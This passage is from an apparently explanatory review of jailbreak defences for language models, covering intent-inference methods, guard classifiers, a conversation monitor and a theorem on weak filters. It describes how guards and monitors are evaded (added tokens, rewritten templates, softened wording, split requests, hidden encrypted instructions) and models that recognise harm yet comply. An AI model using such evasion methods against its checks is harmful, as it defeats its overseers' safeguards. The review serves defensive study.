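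These scores are excellent, but nobody revised the attacks to get past SAID. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such adaptive attacks to future work. They also point out that SAID inherits the weaknesses of the model it protects. The model that the attacker is trying to mislead also writes the summary, and it reads the attacker's text to do so.

### Training the model to state the intent first

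Yeo and colleagues trained the model itself to infer what the user wants. Their method, INTENT-FT, uses fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. It is not strictly an outside defence because it changes the protected model, but like the outside defences, it depends on the user's inferred intent.

Yeo and colleagues' training set contains 100 disguised harmful prompts, each paired with a plain version of the same request. A teacher model received both versions and wrote a short passage that reasons from the disguise to the plain request, followed by a safe reply. The set also contains five times as many ordinary prompts, each with reasoning about what the user wants and then a normal answer. The reasoning never labels a request harmful or harmless, because a wrong label could push the model into a needless refusal. During use, a marker at the end of each prompt makes the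 model state the user's intent before it answers.

Yeo and colleagues tested three models on 100 harmful requests. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 1 to 10 for harm, and only a 10 counted as a success. Unlike the attacks in the SAID experiments, two of these attacks kept trying against the defended model. PAIR had up to 45 attempts at each request, and one success was enough. The second attack starts from a hand-written template and then searches automatically for tokens to add, for up to 1,000 steps. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

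| Model | Attack | No defence | Intention Analysis | INTENT-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | PAIR | 88 | 32 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Template and search | 90 | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | PAIR | 99 | 89 | 22 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Template and search | 99 | 92 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | PAIR | 98 | 60 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Template and search | 63 | 48 | 0 |

INTENT-FT did better than Intention Analysis in every row, often by a wide margin. Both methods held DeepInception to 6% or less.

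The most successful attack obtained fully harmful answers to 49% of the requests, though Yeo and colleagues emphasise that no attack exceeded 50%. With only 100 requests, the true rate for that attack could plausibly be from about 39% to 59%. The strict definition of success also excludes partial help. The same attack's average harm score was 7.5 out of 10, so the 51 answers not counted as successes still averaged about 5.

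A better-designed attack might do more damage. An attack's search is normally guided by the probability of a compliant first word, but that probability doesn't help when the model always begins by stating the user's intent. Yeo and colleagues instead checked the reply for refusal phrases, which is a cruder guide. None of the attacks they ran was designed to make the model state the wrong intent.

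Their results also show that SAID's near-perfect scores are weak evidence about a persistent attacker. Those scores come from Chen and colleagues' static test, where Intention Analysis also looked close to perfect on three models. In their tests, against attackers who could keep trying, Intention Analysis let through 89% and 92% on Qwen. The models and the scoring differ too, so the attacks may not explain the whole gap.

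INTENT-FT had only a modest effect on ordinary work, changing accuracy on three reasoning tests by between −4.8 and +1.9 percentage points. Working out what the user means can also help a model answer safe questions. With the defence, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini refused fewer of 250 safe questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "smash" an exam.

### Training classifiers on intent labels

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, applied the idea to guard classifiers. They selected hard prompts from an existing collection, meaning those that an automatic classifier gave a 35% to 65% probability of being harmful. People then read each prompt, wrote one sentence about what the user wanted, and rated the prompt on a four-point scale from safe to harmful. The resulting dataset, AIMS, has 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

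The simplest way to use the annotations is to train a model to write the human's sentence followed by the label. The most successful way was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many outputs and training favours those that earn a higher reward. The reward for each output was

R = R(format) × R(label) × R(length) × R(intent).

Because the terms are multiplied together, an output with the wrong label gets no reward, however well it describes the intent. Another language model determines the last term by comparing the stated intent with the human's sentence. A second version of the classifier also had to state an intent, but was rewarded only for the format and the label. Comparing the two versions therefore shows what rewarding a correct intent adds.

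Ferrao and colleagues report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier catches most harmful prompts and most of its flags are right. Their classifier averaged 0.836 over five test sets with the intent reward and 0.818 without it. The best existing guard they tested scored 0.809, and GPT-5.4, prompted to act as a classifier, scored 0.815. The improvement from the intent reward is small, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two versions overlap slightly.

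The improvement was also uneven. F1 rose from 0.904 to 0.958 on the test of safe questions with alarming words, and from 0.685 to 0.743 on a set of real users' conversations. On WildGuardTest, which covers adversarial and jailbreak prompts, it fell from 0.871 to 0.863. This suggests that rewarding the classifier for inferring intent correctly helped more with ordinary requests than with disguised attacks. All the test prompts were fixed in advance, so the results don't measure how often someone trying to fool the classifier would succeed.

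### Does the text contain the intent?

The cleaning-products example shows that a text can leave the sender's aim undetermined. Readers can also disagree about the expressed aim. For prompts that more than one person labelled, Ferrao and colleagues measured agreement on the safe or harmful verdict with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

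Ferrao and colleagues found a κ of 0.55. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, that means people gave the same verdict on about 78% of prompts. The new labels also matched the collection's original ones for only 72% of prompts, with most of the disagreement on adversarial prompts. The researchers chose these prompts because they were hard, so agreement on everyday traffic should be higher. But jailbreaks tend to be hard prompts, and a classifier trained on such prompts learns one reader's interpretation where another reader might have disagreed.

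An attacker can also spread a request over several messages, each harmless by itself. A defence that screens each message separately will miss the aim of the whole request. Ferrao and colleagues tested only single prompts, and the attacks used to test SAID and INTENT-FT also fit in one message.

Pratap and colleagues tested four models that had refused every single-message jailbreak, this time with the attacker's requests spread over four turns. Even with a monitor running, OLMo gave harmful help in 5.0% of conversations, Gemma in 21.0%, Qwen in 34.9% and DeepSeek in 75.7%. The single-message and four-turn tests did not use matched sets of prompts, so splitting the requests may not account for all of the difference. The models at least had access to the whole conversation, including the evidence of what the attacker wanted. If an attacker spreads the requests across separate conversations,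 no single record shows the aim.

### Can a reader recover the intent?

Models identify risk far more often when the user states a malicious aim outright. Wen and colleagues put their 455 picture questions to 13 models, first in the original wording and then rewritten to make a malicious intent explicit. GPT-5.1 failed to identify the risk in 34.5% of the original questions but only 1.5% of the rewritten ones. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate fell from 29.7% to 3.5%, and o4-mini's from 52.5% to 0.2%.

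The original questions in this experiment had no hidden aim, so it doesn't measure how well models uncover one. Wen and colleagues removed any question that was dangerous only if the reader assumed bad intentions. They also kept questions that leading models had failed, which pushes up the failure rates for the original wording. The results do show how much the models rely on the user to state the danger. In a third condition, the models received the original questions with a written safety policy for the relevant kind of risk. GPT-5.1's failure rate was then 7.7%. Its ability to find most of the hazards without any sign of bad intent, once it knew what to look for, is an argument for judging potential harm directly.

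Jailbreaks are a more direct test because they deliberately hide the user's aim. Yeo and colleagues found that the intentions the model wrote under Intention Analysis often missed the hidden harm, and that the model then answered in the tone the attack had set. Ferrao and colleagues examined 205 errors that their simplest intent-trained classifier made on WildGuardTest. In 69% of them, the classifier had labelled a harmful prompt safe, often after writing an intent that repeated the prompt's cover story.

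Training can improve the inference. Yeo and colleagues took PAIR prompts that had already worked on undefended models and gave those models the intentions that INTENT-FT models had written for the same prompts. The attacks then succeeded far less often against Llama and almost never against GPT-4.1 mini. The disguised prompts therefore contained enough evidence for a trained model to infer the aim.

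Recovering an aim from a conversation is harder, and the August 2026 audit included a monitor designed for that task. In the published design, the monitor reads the conversation so far after each user message, estimates the probability that the user's intent is harmful, and stops the exchange if the estimate is too high. The design does not specify how to combine evidence over time, so Pratap and colleagues chose a standard statistical rule called CUSUM (cumulative sum). Each message i gets a score ℓᵢ, which is positive if the message looks more like part of an attack than like ordinary talk, and negative if it does not. The rule keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

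Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ), starting from G₀ = 0.

The monitor raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold h. If h = 2, messages that each score 0.8 give totals of 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4, so the monitor raises an alarm at the third message. Four polite messages with scores of −0.5, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.4 give totals of 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.4, so it raises no alarm.

Jailbreaks succeeded in 2,526 of 6,000 conversations, and a monitor that infers what the user wants flagged 306 of those (12.1%). It also flagged 523 of the 3,474 conversations in which the attack failed (15.1%), so it was slightly more likely to flag a failed attack than a successful one. According to Pratap and colleagues, the monitor's developers had reported 93% success on their own test set.

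The stopping rule, CUSUM, may explain part of this gap. It adds up evidence one message at a time, so it does badly when the aim is visible only in the messages taken together, which is the case the published design was meant to handle. Half of the 6,000 records used a keyword scorer, which judges wording, and the other half used a language model. The audit reports only the combined result, so the language model may have done much better or worse than 12.1%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the gap also arose because the attacks in the original test set were more conspicuous than theirs.

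The 15.1% figure is also hard to interpret. The audit calls those 3,474 conversations clean, but it does not describe adding any harmless conversations to the test, so the ones it calls clean may be attacks that failed. If an alarm ended the conversation, some may have failed because the monitor stopped them. On the most generous assumption, the 523 it flagged among them would all have succeeded otherwise, and the monitor flagged 829 of 3,049 dangerous conversations, or 27%, which is still far below 93%.

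### Does recognition lead to refusal?

A model may identify a harmful aim correctly and help anyway. In *Safety for Whom?* (October 2026), Han, Jeon and colleagues measured understanding and refusal separately. They wrote 2,902 harmful spoken requests for assistants like those in smart glasses, and paired each with a short video from the user's point of view. They recorded whether each of nine models refused. In separate questions, they asked the model what the user wanted to do, whether it could cause harm, who would suffer and how. They counted a request as understood if the model named the right action and scored at least 3 out of 5 for its answers about the harm.

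Across the nine models, the refusal rate was 50.2% for requests that the model understood and 24.4% for the rest. Understanding went with more refusals, but half of the understood requests still got an answer. The rates for individual models, calculated from the study's breakdown, vary a great deal:

| Model | Requests understood | Refused when understood | Refused when not understood |
|---|---|---|---|
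| Muse Spark 1.2 | 83% | 88% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48% | 63% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 47% | 30% | 18% |
| Baichuan-Omni 1.5 | 20% | 36% | 33% |

Gemini understood far more requests than Gemma but was less likely to refuse the ones it understood. When a user asked for help secretly recording someone, Gemini gave practical advice, even though it correctly described the user's aim and the harm to the other person's privacy when asked about them separately. Baichuan refused at almost the same rate whether or not it understood the request.

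The study provides limited evidence about jailbreaks because its requests were harmful but not disguised to get around a refusal. The questions about harm were also separate from the request, so a model might recognise a danger when asked about it but never consider it while answering. Intention Analysis and INTENT-FT address this second problem by making the model state the intent before it answers. The comparison between understood and other requests is also not a controlled experiment, since the requests that are easiest to understand may also be the most blatant.

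In jailbreak experiments, Yeo and colleagues gave undefended models correct statements of the user's intent. This helped Qwen much less than Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, which they attribute to Qwen's weaker safety training. They also retrained models on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, to imitate an attacker who can modify a model. Under Intention Analysis, a retrained model could still identify a request as harmful and then fulfil it, and the attack success rate on the retrained Llama was 62%.

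A defence can also infer the user's intent correctly and still wrongly refuse. Ferrao and colleagues found harmless prompts for which two of their classifiers wrote nearly the same intent but gave opposite labels. The simpler classifier inferred the intent correctly but still labelled the request harmful, apparently because of an alarming word.

The designs differ in how much they depend on this third premise. Intention Analysis and INTENT-FT let the model decide whether to refuse after it has stated the intent. SAID enforces a refusal by rule, but only for aims that the model would refuse if they were stated plainly. A separate classifier lets the operator's software block a prompt regardless of what the protected model would have done, so the outcome depends on whether the classifier's label is right.

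## Why a small change to a prompt misleads a separate classifier

Meta, Google, IBM, Alibaba and other companies publish guard classifiers that anyone can place in front of a language model. Most of these guards are themselves small language models. Developers make them by fine-tuning a general model, often one with one to nine billion parameters, on prompts and answers labelled safe or unsafe.

To check a prompt, the operator's software puts it into a template along with a written policy that lists the forbidden subjects. The guard then produces a short verdict, such as "unsafe", or a score that the software compares with a threshold. The template's wording can affect the guard's accuracy a good deal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested five guards with seven templates each. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard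 8B stayed within one percentage point, while Google's ShieldGemma 2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%.

### Two functions of the same text

The guard and the protected model compute different functions of the same prompt x. Let g(x) be 1 if the guard flags the prompt and 0 if it passes it, and let m(x) be 1 if the model would answer with forbidden help. An attack works on any prompt for which

g(x) = 0 and m(x) = 1.

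An attacker only needs an edit that brings the guard's score below the threshold and leaves the model able to follow the request. If the threshold is 0.50 and the guard scores a harmful request at 0.62, an edit that lowers the score by 0.13 is enough. The same edit may have no effect on the model, because the model has different parameters and performs a different task.

The first of several reasons the two functions differ is that a guard's labelled examples cover far less than the text a general model learns from. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) notes that developers trained most available guards on data derived from a single collection, HH-RLHF, which is unlikely to include coded messages. That training therefore doesn't determine how a guard classifies such a message.

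A guard and the model it protects may also split the same text into different tokens if they come from different developers. A misspelled word can then be one familiar token for the model but four unusual ones for the guard. *Gamma-Guard* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces guards' weakness against jailbreaks to the embedding layer, the first stage of the network, which turns each token into a list of numbers. It found that attacks shift these numbers and that the shifts carry through the later layers. A guard built from the same family as the protected model may share its tokeniser, but other differences remain.

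A general model may also handle languages that barely appear in the guard's examples. Young cites earlier studies in which guards did consistently worse outside English. Young's test and Bassani and Sanchez's both used English prompts, so neither measures this.

Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, raises a similar problem. If the guard accepts less text than the model, the operator has to shorten or split the prompt, and the guard may never receive all the relevant parts together.

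Finally, the protected model is usually more capable than the guard. It may be able to decode a message or follow a complicated set of instructions that the guard can't, in which case the guard classifies the text without having recovered its meaning.

### One added token

Bassani and Sanchez, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 13 guards and the general model Mistral 7B under two different instructions, making 15 classifiers in all. Each classifier judged 100 blatantly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones, first in plain form and then with various changes. Some changes were simple, such as typing errors, disguised keywords, codes and veiled wording. Others were attacks designed for chat models, including GCG, the automatic search for added tokens, which the researchers ran directly against each classifier.

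A single added token made the classifiers miss 44.5% of the unsafe prompts on average. They missed about 7% with no change at all, so the token accounts for roughly 37 points. Two tokens raised the average to 78%, and four to 96%. The averages hide large differences, as these results for six of the guards show (all figures are percentages):

| Guard | Unsafe, plain: missed | Unsafe, one token: missed | Unsafe, four tokens: missed | Unsafe, veiled wording: missed | Safe, in a jailbreak template: flagged |
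|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B (IBM) | 1 | 8 | 93 | 9 | 85 |
| Llama Guard Defensive (Nvidia) | 0 | 15 | 81 | 21 | 52 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 1 | 54 | 100 | 32 | 8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 28 | 61 | 97 | 49 | 7 |
| MD-Judge (academic) | 3 | 78 | 100 | 39 | 89 |
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 8 | 97 | 100 | 50 | 4 |
| Mean of all 15 | 7 | 44.5 | 96 | 30 | 32 |

Granite Guardian 3.1 2B held up best against a single token, but the last column suggests that some of its other results look good because it also flags many safe prompts. Bassani and Sanchez put the safe prompts into 84 jailbreak templates that users had shared online, and this guard flagged 85% of the results. It also flagged 92% of safe prompts in which look-alike symbols replaced some letters. MD-Judge flagged every unsafe prompt in all 84 templates, but it also flagged 89% of the safe prompts in them.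 These guards seem to have learned to flag the template or the odd spelling, whatever the request. Bassani and Sanchez point out that some of the templates may be objectionable in themselves, which would justify some of the flags. No guard flagged more than 3% of the safe prompts when they were unaltered, so a false-positive rate measured only on unaltered prompts would not reveal the problem.

A second test supports this explanation. The four Granite guards missed at most 2% of unsafe prompts under DeepInception, the attack that hides a request in layers of fiction. Bassani and Sanchez then rewrote the attack's template while keeping its logic, and the guards missed 29% to 98%. A prompt counted as missed if any of the five versions of the template got it through.

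The templates also show how much repeated attempts help an attacker. Averaged over the templates, Llama Guard 3 8B missed only 10% of the unsafe prompts. Yet each of the 100 prompts got past it with at least one of the 84 templates, and the same was true of eight other classifiers.

Several guards treated safe and unsafe prompts the same when the prompts were written in one common code. Llama Guard 3 8B passed all 200 coded prompts, and Llama Guard Defensive flagged all 200.

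These figures are miss rates for guards alone, and nobody checked whether a protected model would have answered the altered prompts. An attacker would need tokens that get past the guard without spoiling the jailbreak. Bassani and Sanchez consider finding such tokens plausible but did not attempt it. The GCG search also requires a copy of the guard, which is easy to get if the guard is published. Llama Guard 3 8B had more than a million downloads by February 2025, over half of the total for all published guards.

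### Familiar and new prompts

In a November 2025 study, Young tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts to see whether guards do well in tests because the test prompts are public. Young took 1,300 of the prompts from published collections and wrote the other 145, many of which present a harmful request as business or research. All the guards did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard 8B, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

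The two sets are not directly comparable, however. The familiar set contains about 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new set contains 135 harmful prompts and ten harmless ones. A guard that passes nearly everything gets most of the harmless prompts right, so it will score far better on the familiar set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. The last two columns below give approximate rates for harmful prompts alone, calculated from Young's totals, with a range where the exact rate depends on how the guard classified the ten harmless prompts. All figures are percentages.

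| Guard | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, new | Harmless prompts not passed | Harmful caught, familiar | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 8.8 | about 90 | 29–36 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 8.2 | about 84 | 37–45 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 12.0 | about 82 | 43–50 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 34.3 | about 50 | 46–53 |
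| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 2.7 | about 22 | 19–27 |

The drop is real and very large for the three strongest guards. Llama Guard 3 8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its reported fall of 26 points disappears. Young also suggests that smaller guards may generalise better, since the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 was more accurate than the 8B one. But the 1B version failed to pass 36% of harmless prompts, so it may flag more prompts whether or not they are harmful.

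Young leaves the cause of the drop open, since the guards' developers may have trained on the public prompts, or the new prompts may just be harder. Some of the labels are also debatable. One published example of a new prompt asks which security measures protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information), and it seems reasonable for a guard to pass that question. With 145 prompts from one author, the exact size of the drop means little, but a fall of more than 50 points is too large to be caused by a few bad labels.

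Two of the guards sometimes answered the prompt, like the chat models they were built from, instead of classifying it. By an automatic count, this happened in 13.6% of responses from Nvidia's Nemotron Safety 8B and 11.1% from Granite Guardian 3.2 5B. Young treats this as a new way to obtain harmful text, but users don't normally receive a guard's output, so the more practical problem is a missing verdict. How the operator handles this matters a lot. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B labelled only 12.5% of harmful prompts safe, and most of its other errors on these prompts were unclear verdicts. A system that blocked every prompt without a clear "safe" would stop 87.5% of the harmful ones, along with about a third of the harmless ones.

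### General models as guards

If a guard fails because it understands less than the protected model, a more capable guard should do better. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared five specialised products with six general models that they simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. The title refers to a claim in AI research that general methods using more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. Their test used 990 harmless, borderline and harmful prompts, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions of them.

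| System | Plain harmful prompts caught (%) | Jailbreaks caught (%) | Harmless prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6 | 89.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4 | 60.5 | 0.7 |
| NeMo (Nvidia) | 86.2 | 79.5 | 18.9 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5 | 77.8 | 10.1 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2 | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 4.9 | 54.5 | 0.6 |

The headings of the two detection columns appear to be swapped in the published summary. The order here matches Mariaccia and colleagues' text and their separate results for plain prompts in each harm category.

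GPT-4 did best overall, and all six general models ranked above all five products. The comparison is a little unfair to the products. Prompt Guard is designed to detect jailbreaks, so it failed to flag plainly worded harmful requests mostly because they are outside its scope. Meta's Llama Guard 4 12B, which is designed to judge content, caught about 63% of the plain requests, still well below GPT-4. NeMo, the best of the five products, was GPT-3.5 with elaborate instructions. The results therefore favour more capable models, whether or not they are packaged as products. GPT-4 also helped to label the prompts, which may have raised its score, although two experts reviewed the labels.

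Even GPT-4's false-positive rate of 1.5% is too high for a service where attacks are rare.

The later study *BELLS-O* (2026) finds that whether specialised classifiers or general models work better depends on the task. Specialised classifiers matched general models on ordinary content moderation and responded faster. On harmful requests that an attacker had disguised, only general models had both a high detection rate and an acceptable false-alarm rate, but they were slower and cost more. Two specialised detectors did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions inside material that a model reads.

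Using the protected model as its own guard would remove the differences in tokenisation, language and capability, but its classifications and answers could still disagree, because classifying a request is a different task from answering it. Mariaccia and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests that it labelled harmful when asked separately, and Mistral Large answered more than half. This kind of disagreement helps the operator, since a separate call to the same model could have blocked those answers.

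### Counting only what the model would answer

The detection rates so far count every harmful prompt equally, even though a guard adds no protection when it flags a request the model would have refused anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured how much guards add to the model's own refusals.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of each. Language models and two people checked that the aim stayed the same. Karne gave each version to Google's Gemma 4 31B eight times and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

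Each guard ran at a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from WildChat, the collection of real users' chats. For the indirect requests, Qwen3Guard's rates work out to approximately these counts:

| | Model would refuse | Model would answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard flags | 169 | 88 | 257 |
| Guard passes | 138 | 252 | 390 |
| Total | 307 | 340 | 647 |

An ordinary test would show the guard catching 257 of 647 requests, or 40%. Of these, the 169 in the first column make no difference to what the user receives. The guard changes the outcome only for the 88 in the second column, which are 26% of the 340 requests that would otherwise have got through.

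The ranking of guards can reverse when only indirect requests that the model answers are counted. On blunt requests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% and gpt-oss-safeguard, a much larger guard from OpenAI, flagged 76%. On indirect requests that the model answers, Llama Guard 3 flagged 4%, WildGuard 47% and gpt-oss-safeguard 55%. Someone choosing a guard by its results on blunt requests would pick Llama Guard 3, which adds almost no protection against the indirect requests where the model is weakest.

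At every level of bluntness, all four guards caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered. Three detectors that read the model's activations had the same weakness. Karne's title slightly overstates this finding. The model refuses 98% of blunt requests, so nearly all the blunt requests a guard catches must be ones the model already refuses. With indirect wording, about 85% of Llama Guard 3's flags fell on requests the model would refuse, but only about half of gpt-oss-safeguard's did.

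A looser threshold didn't remove the gap. With 10% of harmless messages flagged, the guards were still 1.7 times as likely, on average, to catch a refused request as an answered one. Combining detectors barely helped either, because they tend to miss the same requests. One pair reduced the number of harmful requests that got through from 153 to 108, out of the 344 that the model refuses when blunt but answers when softened. But flagging a prompt whenever either detector flags it also raised false alarms, to 1.8%, and at that rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 116.

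The likely reason is that both the guard and the model treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne tested this in Qwen3Guard using indirect requests that the model answers. While the guard processed these requests, Karne added the average difference between its activations for blunt and indirect requests. The guard then flagged 100% of the requests, up from 26%, although their text had not changed. A random change of the same size to the activations had no effect.

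One objection is that an indirect request is more ambiguous. As the cleaning-products example showed, a text can leave the sender's aim open, and more of the people who use softer wording probably have honest aims. Karne replies that two automatic graders, judging the model's answers as responses to the original, undisguised requests, rated them harmful for 86% of the 344 requests. This shows that the answers could do harm, but not that most people who send such messages intend any, so some of the guards' misses may be defensible for moderately dangerous requests.

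Karne also tried to fix this weakness by training Qwen3Guard on about 450 of the requests and testing it on the rest. After training on harmful requests in all three wordings, the guard caught 98% of the indirect requests that the model answers. But it also flagged 16% of harmless messages with indirect wording, because every indirect example in its training had been harmful. When Karne added harmless messages in all three wordings, that rate fell to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the answered requests. However, the new guard flagged 9.4% of safe questions that contain alarming words, up from 0.4%.

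A common remedy for that problem is to train on safe prompts that look harmful. When Karne added 1,350 of them to a guard trained on harmful requests only in their original wording, the share of answered requests it caught fell from 42% to under 4%. The safe prompts were mostly indirect, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety. When a style of wording appears under only one label, the guard learns to use the style as a shortcut for that label, which creates another way for the guard and the model to disagree.

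### A theorem about filters weaker than the model

Better training might remove many of these failures. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue that it can't remove all of them if the filter has much less computing power than the model. Their main theorem rests on four premises:

1. The operator has a powerful model that it does not trust, and some prompts make this model produce harmful output.
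2. Ordinary prompts are varied. A simple program G can generate innocent ones, and doing so uses up many random bits.
3. The filter has to pass nearly all of these innocent prompts, and it runs significantly faster than the model. It can query the model during training but doesn't have full access to the model's internals when it is in use.
4. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that nobody can solve without a set amount of computing time, even with many computers working in parallel.

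The conclusion is that, for any such G, there is a second program G′, about as fast as G, that can write prompts that make some model M′ produce harmful output. No filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can tell the prompts of G′ from those of G. Formally, if the original model needs about t steps per token, the result covers filters that take far fewer than tᵋ steps, for some constant ε between 0 and 1.

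The proof depends on the random bits in the second premise. A program that writes text uses random bits to choose each word. G′ replaces those bits with an encrypted instruction, which also looks random, so the text looks ordinary. M′ works back from the text to the bits, solves a puzzle to obtain the key, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter that must finish sooner than M′ doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the key it cannot detect the instruction.

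The puzzle is to start with a number r and square it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. If n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, someone who doesn't know the factors of n has to work through ten squarings, which give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11, so they can divide 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then compute 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and an enormous t, this shortcut still takes moments, while the squarings take as long as the maker chose. Cryptographers believe that no one can speed up the squarings without knowing the factors, but nobody has proved it.

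The theorem shows that a model like M′ can exist, but M′ is built to look for hidden instructions and ordinary chat models are not. Ball and colleagues accept that the model is contrived but argue that such results have often anticipated real attacks. Their example is the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts, through a weakness that experts had once regarded as a theoretical edge case. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how often an actual guard will fail. The theorem also leaves ε unspecified, so it doesn't establish whether a guard with a quarter of the model's parameters is weak enough to be covered. It does rule out a general guarantee that a filter that uses little compute can protect every model. The coded prompts in the Joint Research Centre's test are a crude everyday parallel, since there too a capable model can do decoding that the guard doesn't.

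A filter as capable as the model falls outside the theorem, because it also has time to solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues reply that the operator could then use the filter in place of the untrusted model, and would in any case have to make sure that the filter itself was safe. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because the filter could be a second copy of the protected model, used only to judge requests. In Mariaccia and colleagues' experiment, models used this way labelled as harmful many requests they would have answered. A second copy roughly doubles the computing for each prompt and may share the model's blind spots, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

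Two further theorems cover filters of any practical strength. They assume either that the attacker and the model share a secret key, or that the model has a public key that the attacker can use to encrypt instructions. In both cases the model is built to cooperate with the attacker, so these results apply to sabotaged models, not ordinary jailbreaks. Another theorem extends the argument to filters that rewrite prompts, provided some hidden mark in the text can survive the rewriting.

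A filter on answers has more information than a filter on prompts, and Ball and colleagues need a stranger assumption to show that it can fail. They suppose that an outside standard, which neither the model nor the filter can consult, determines whether an answer is harmful. They then construct a model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The assumption might fit a business plan whose bad effects emerge only later, but it has little bearing on a recipe for a weapon, where the harm is visible in the text.

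### Raising the attacker's costs

Defences reported to be robust often fail once attackers adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

A defender can argue that a guard is useful even if it can be broken, because it may make attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they argue that a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day offers no security in the cryptographic sense. That is the right standard for a claim that a defence is robust, but an operator may only want to stop people who would give up after an hour.

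Whether the extra cost deters anyone depends on how often an attacker can reuse a successful attack. If an attack costs $1,000 to find and works only once, the harmful answer costs $1,000, but if it works for 10,000 requests before the operator notices, each answer costs ten cents. This is one reason Anthropic aimed its Constitutional Classifiers at universal jailbreaks.

How hard the attack is also depends on where the attacker can practise. If anyone can download the guard, the attacker can run the whole search on their own computer, unnoticed. With a private guard, every attempt goes through the operator's service, where the operator can count flags and close accounts. If each attempt had a 5% chance of passing and the operator closed an account at the first flag, the attacker would need 20 accounts on average for one success. Honest users would also lose their accounts whenever the guard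 wrongly flagged them, so few operators could act on a single flag.

Guards are probably most effective against people who copy well-known templates. Llama Guard 3 8B, for instance, caught about 90% of unsafe prompts in the shared templates, so a person who tries one template and gives up will usually fail. Karne's indirect requests needed only softer wording, with no search or technical skill, yet Llama Guard 3 let through 96% of those the model would answer.

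## Checking the prompt, the answer or the whole exchange

Karne, Young, and Bassani and Sanchez tested guards on prompts alone. An operator can also check the answers, but each check covers only half of the conversation. Suppose a publisher runs an assistant that answers readers' questions about a forthcoming detective novel, and forbids it to reveal the murderer. A reader asks, "Is it the gardener?" A prompt check runs before the model replies, so it can't take into account whether the model will decline or give the ending away. Blocking the question would prevent a leak, but also turn away readers whom the model would have handled properly.

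If the model replies "Yes", an answer check receives only that word, which appears in many harmless conversations and does not refer to a gardener or a murder.

| Question | Answer: "Yes" | Answer: "I can't tell you" |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the gardener? | Reveals the ending | Harmless |
| Is the novel set in Scotland? | Harmless | Harmless |

A system that checks the prompt and the answer separately normally blocks an exchange if either check flags it. The prompt check can then block only whole rows of this table, and the answer check only whole columns, so blocking the one harmful combination also blocks a harmless one. An exchange classifier reads the prompt and answer together, so it can block the harmful combination without blocking the others.

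Many harmful answers, such as a recipe for a weapon, are recognisable without the prompt. But checking the prompt and answer separately becomes a serious weakness when an attacker deliberately makes the answer depend on the prompt for its meaning.

### The input and output classifiers of 2025

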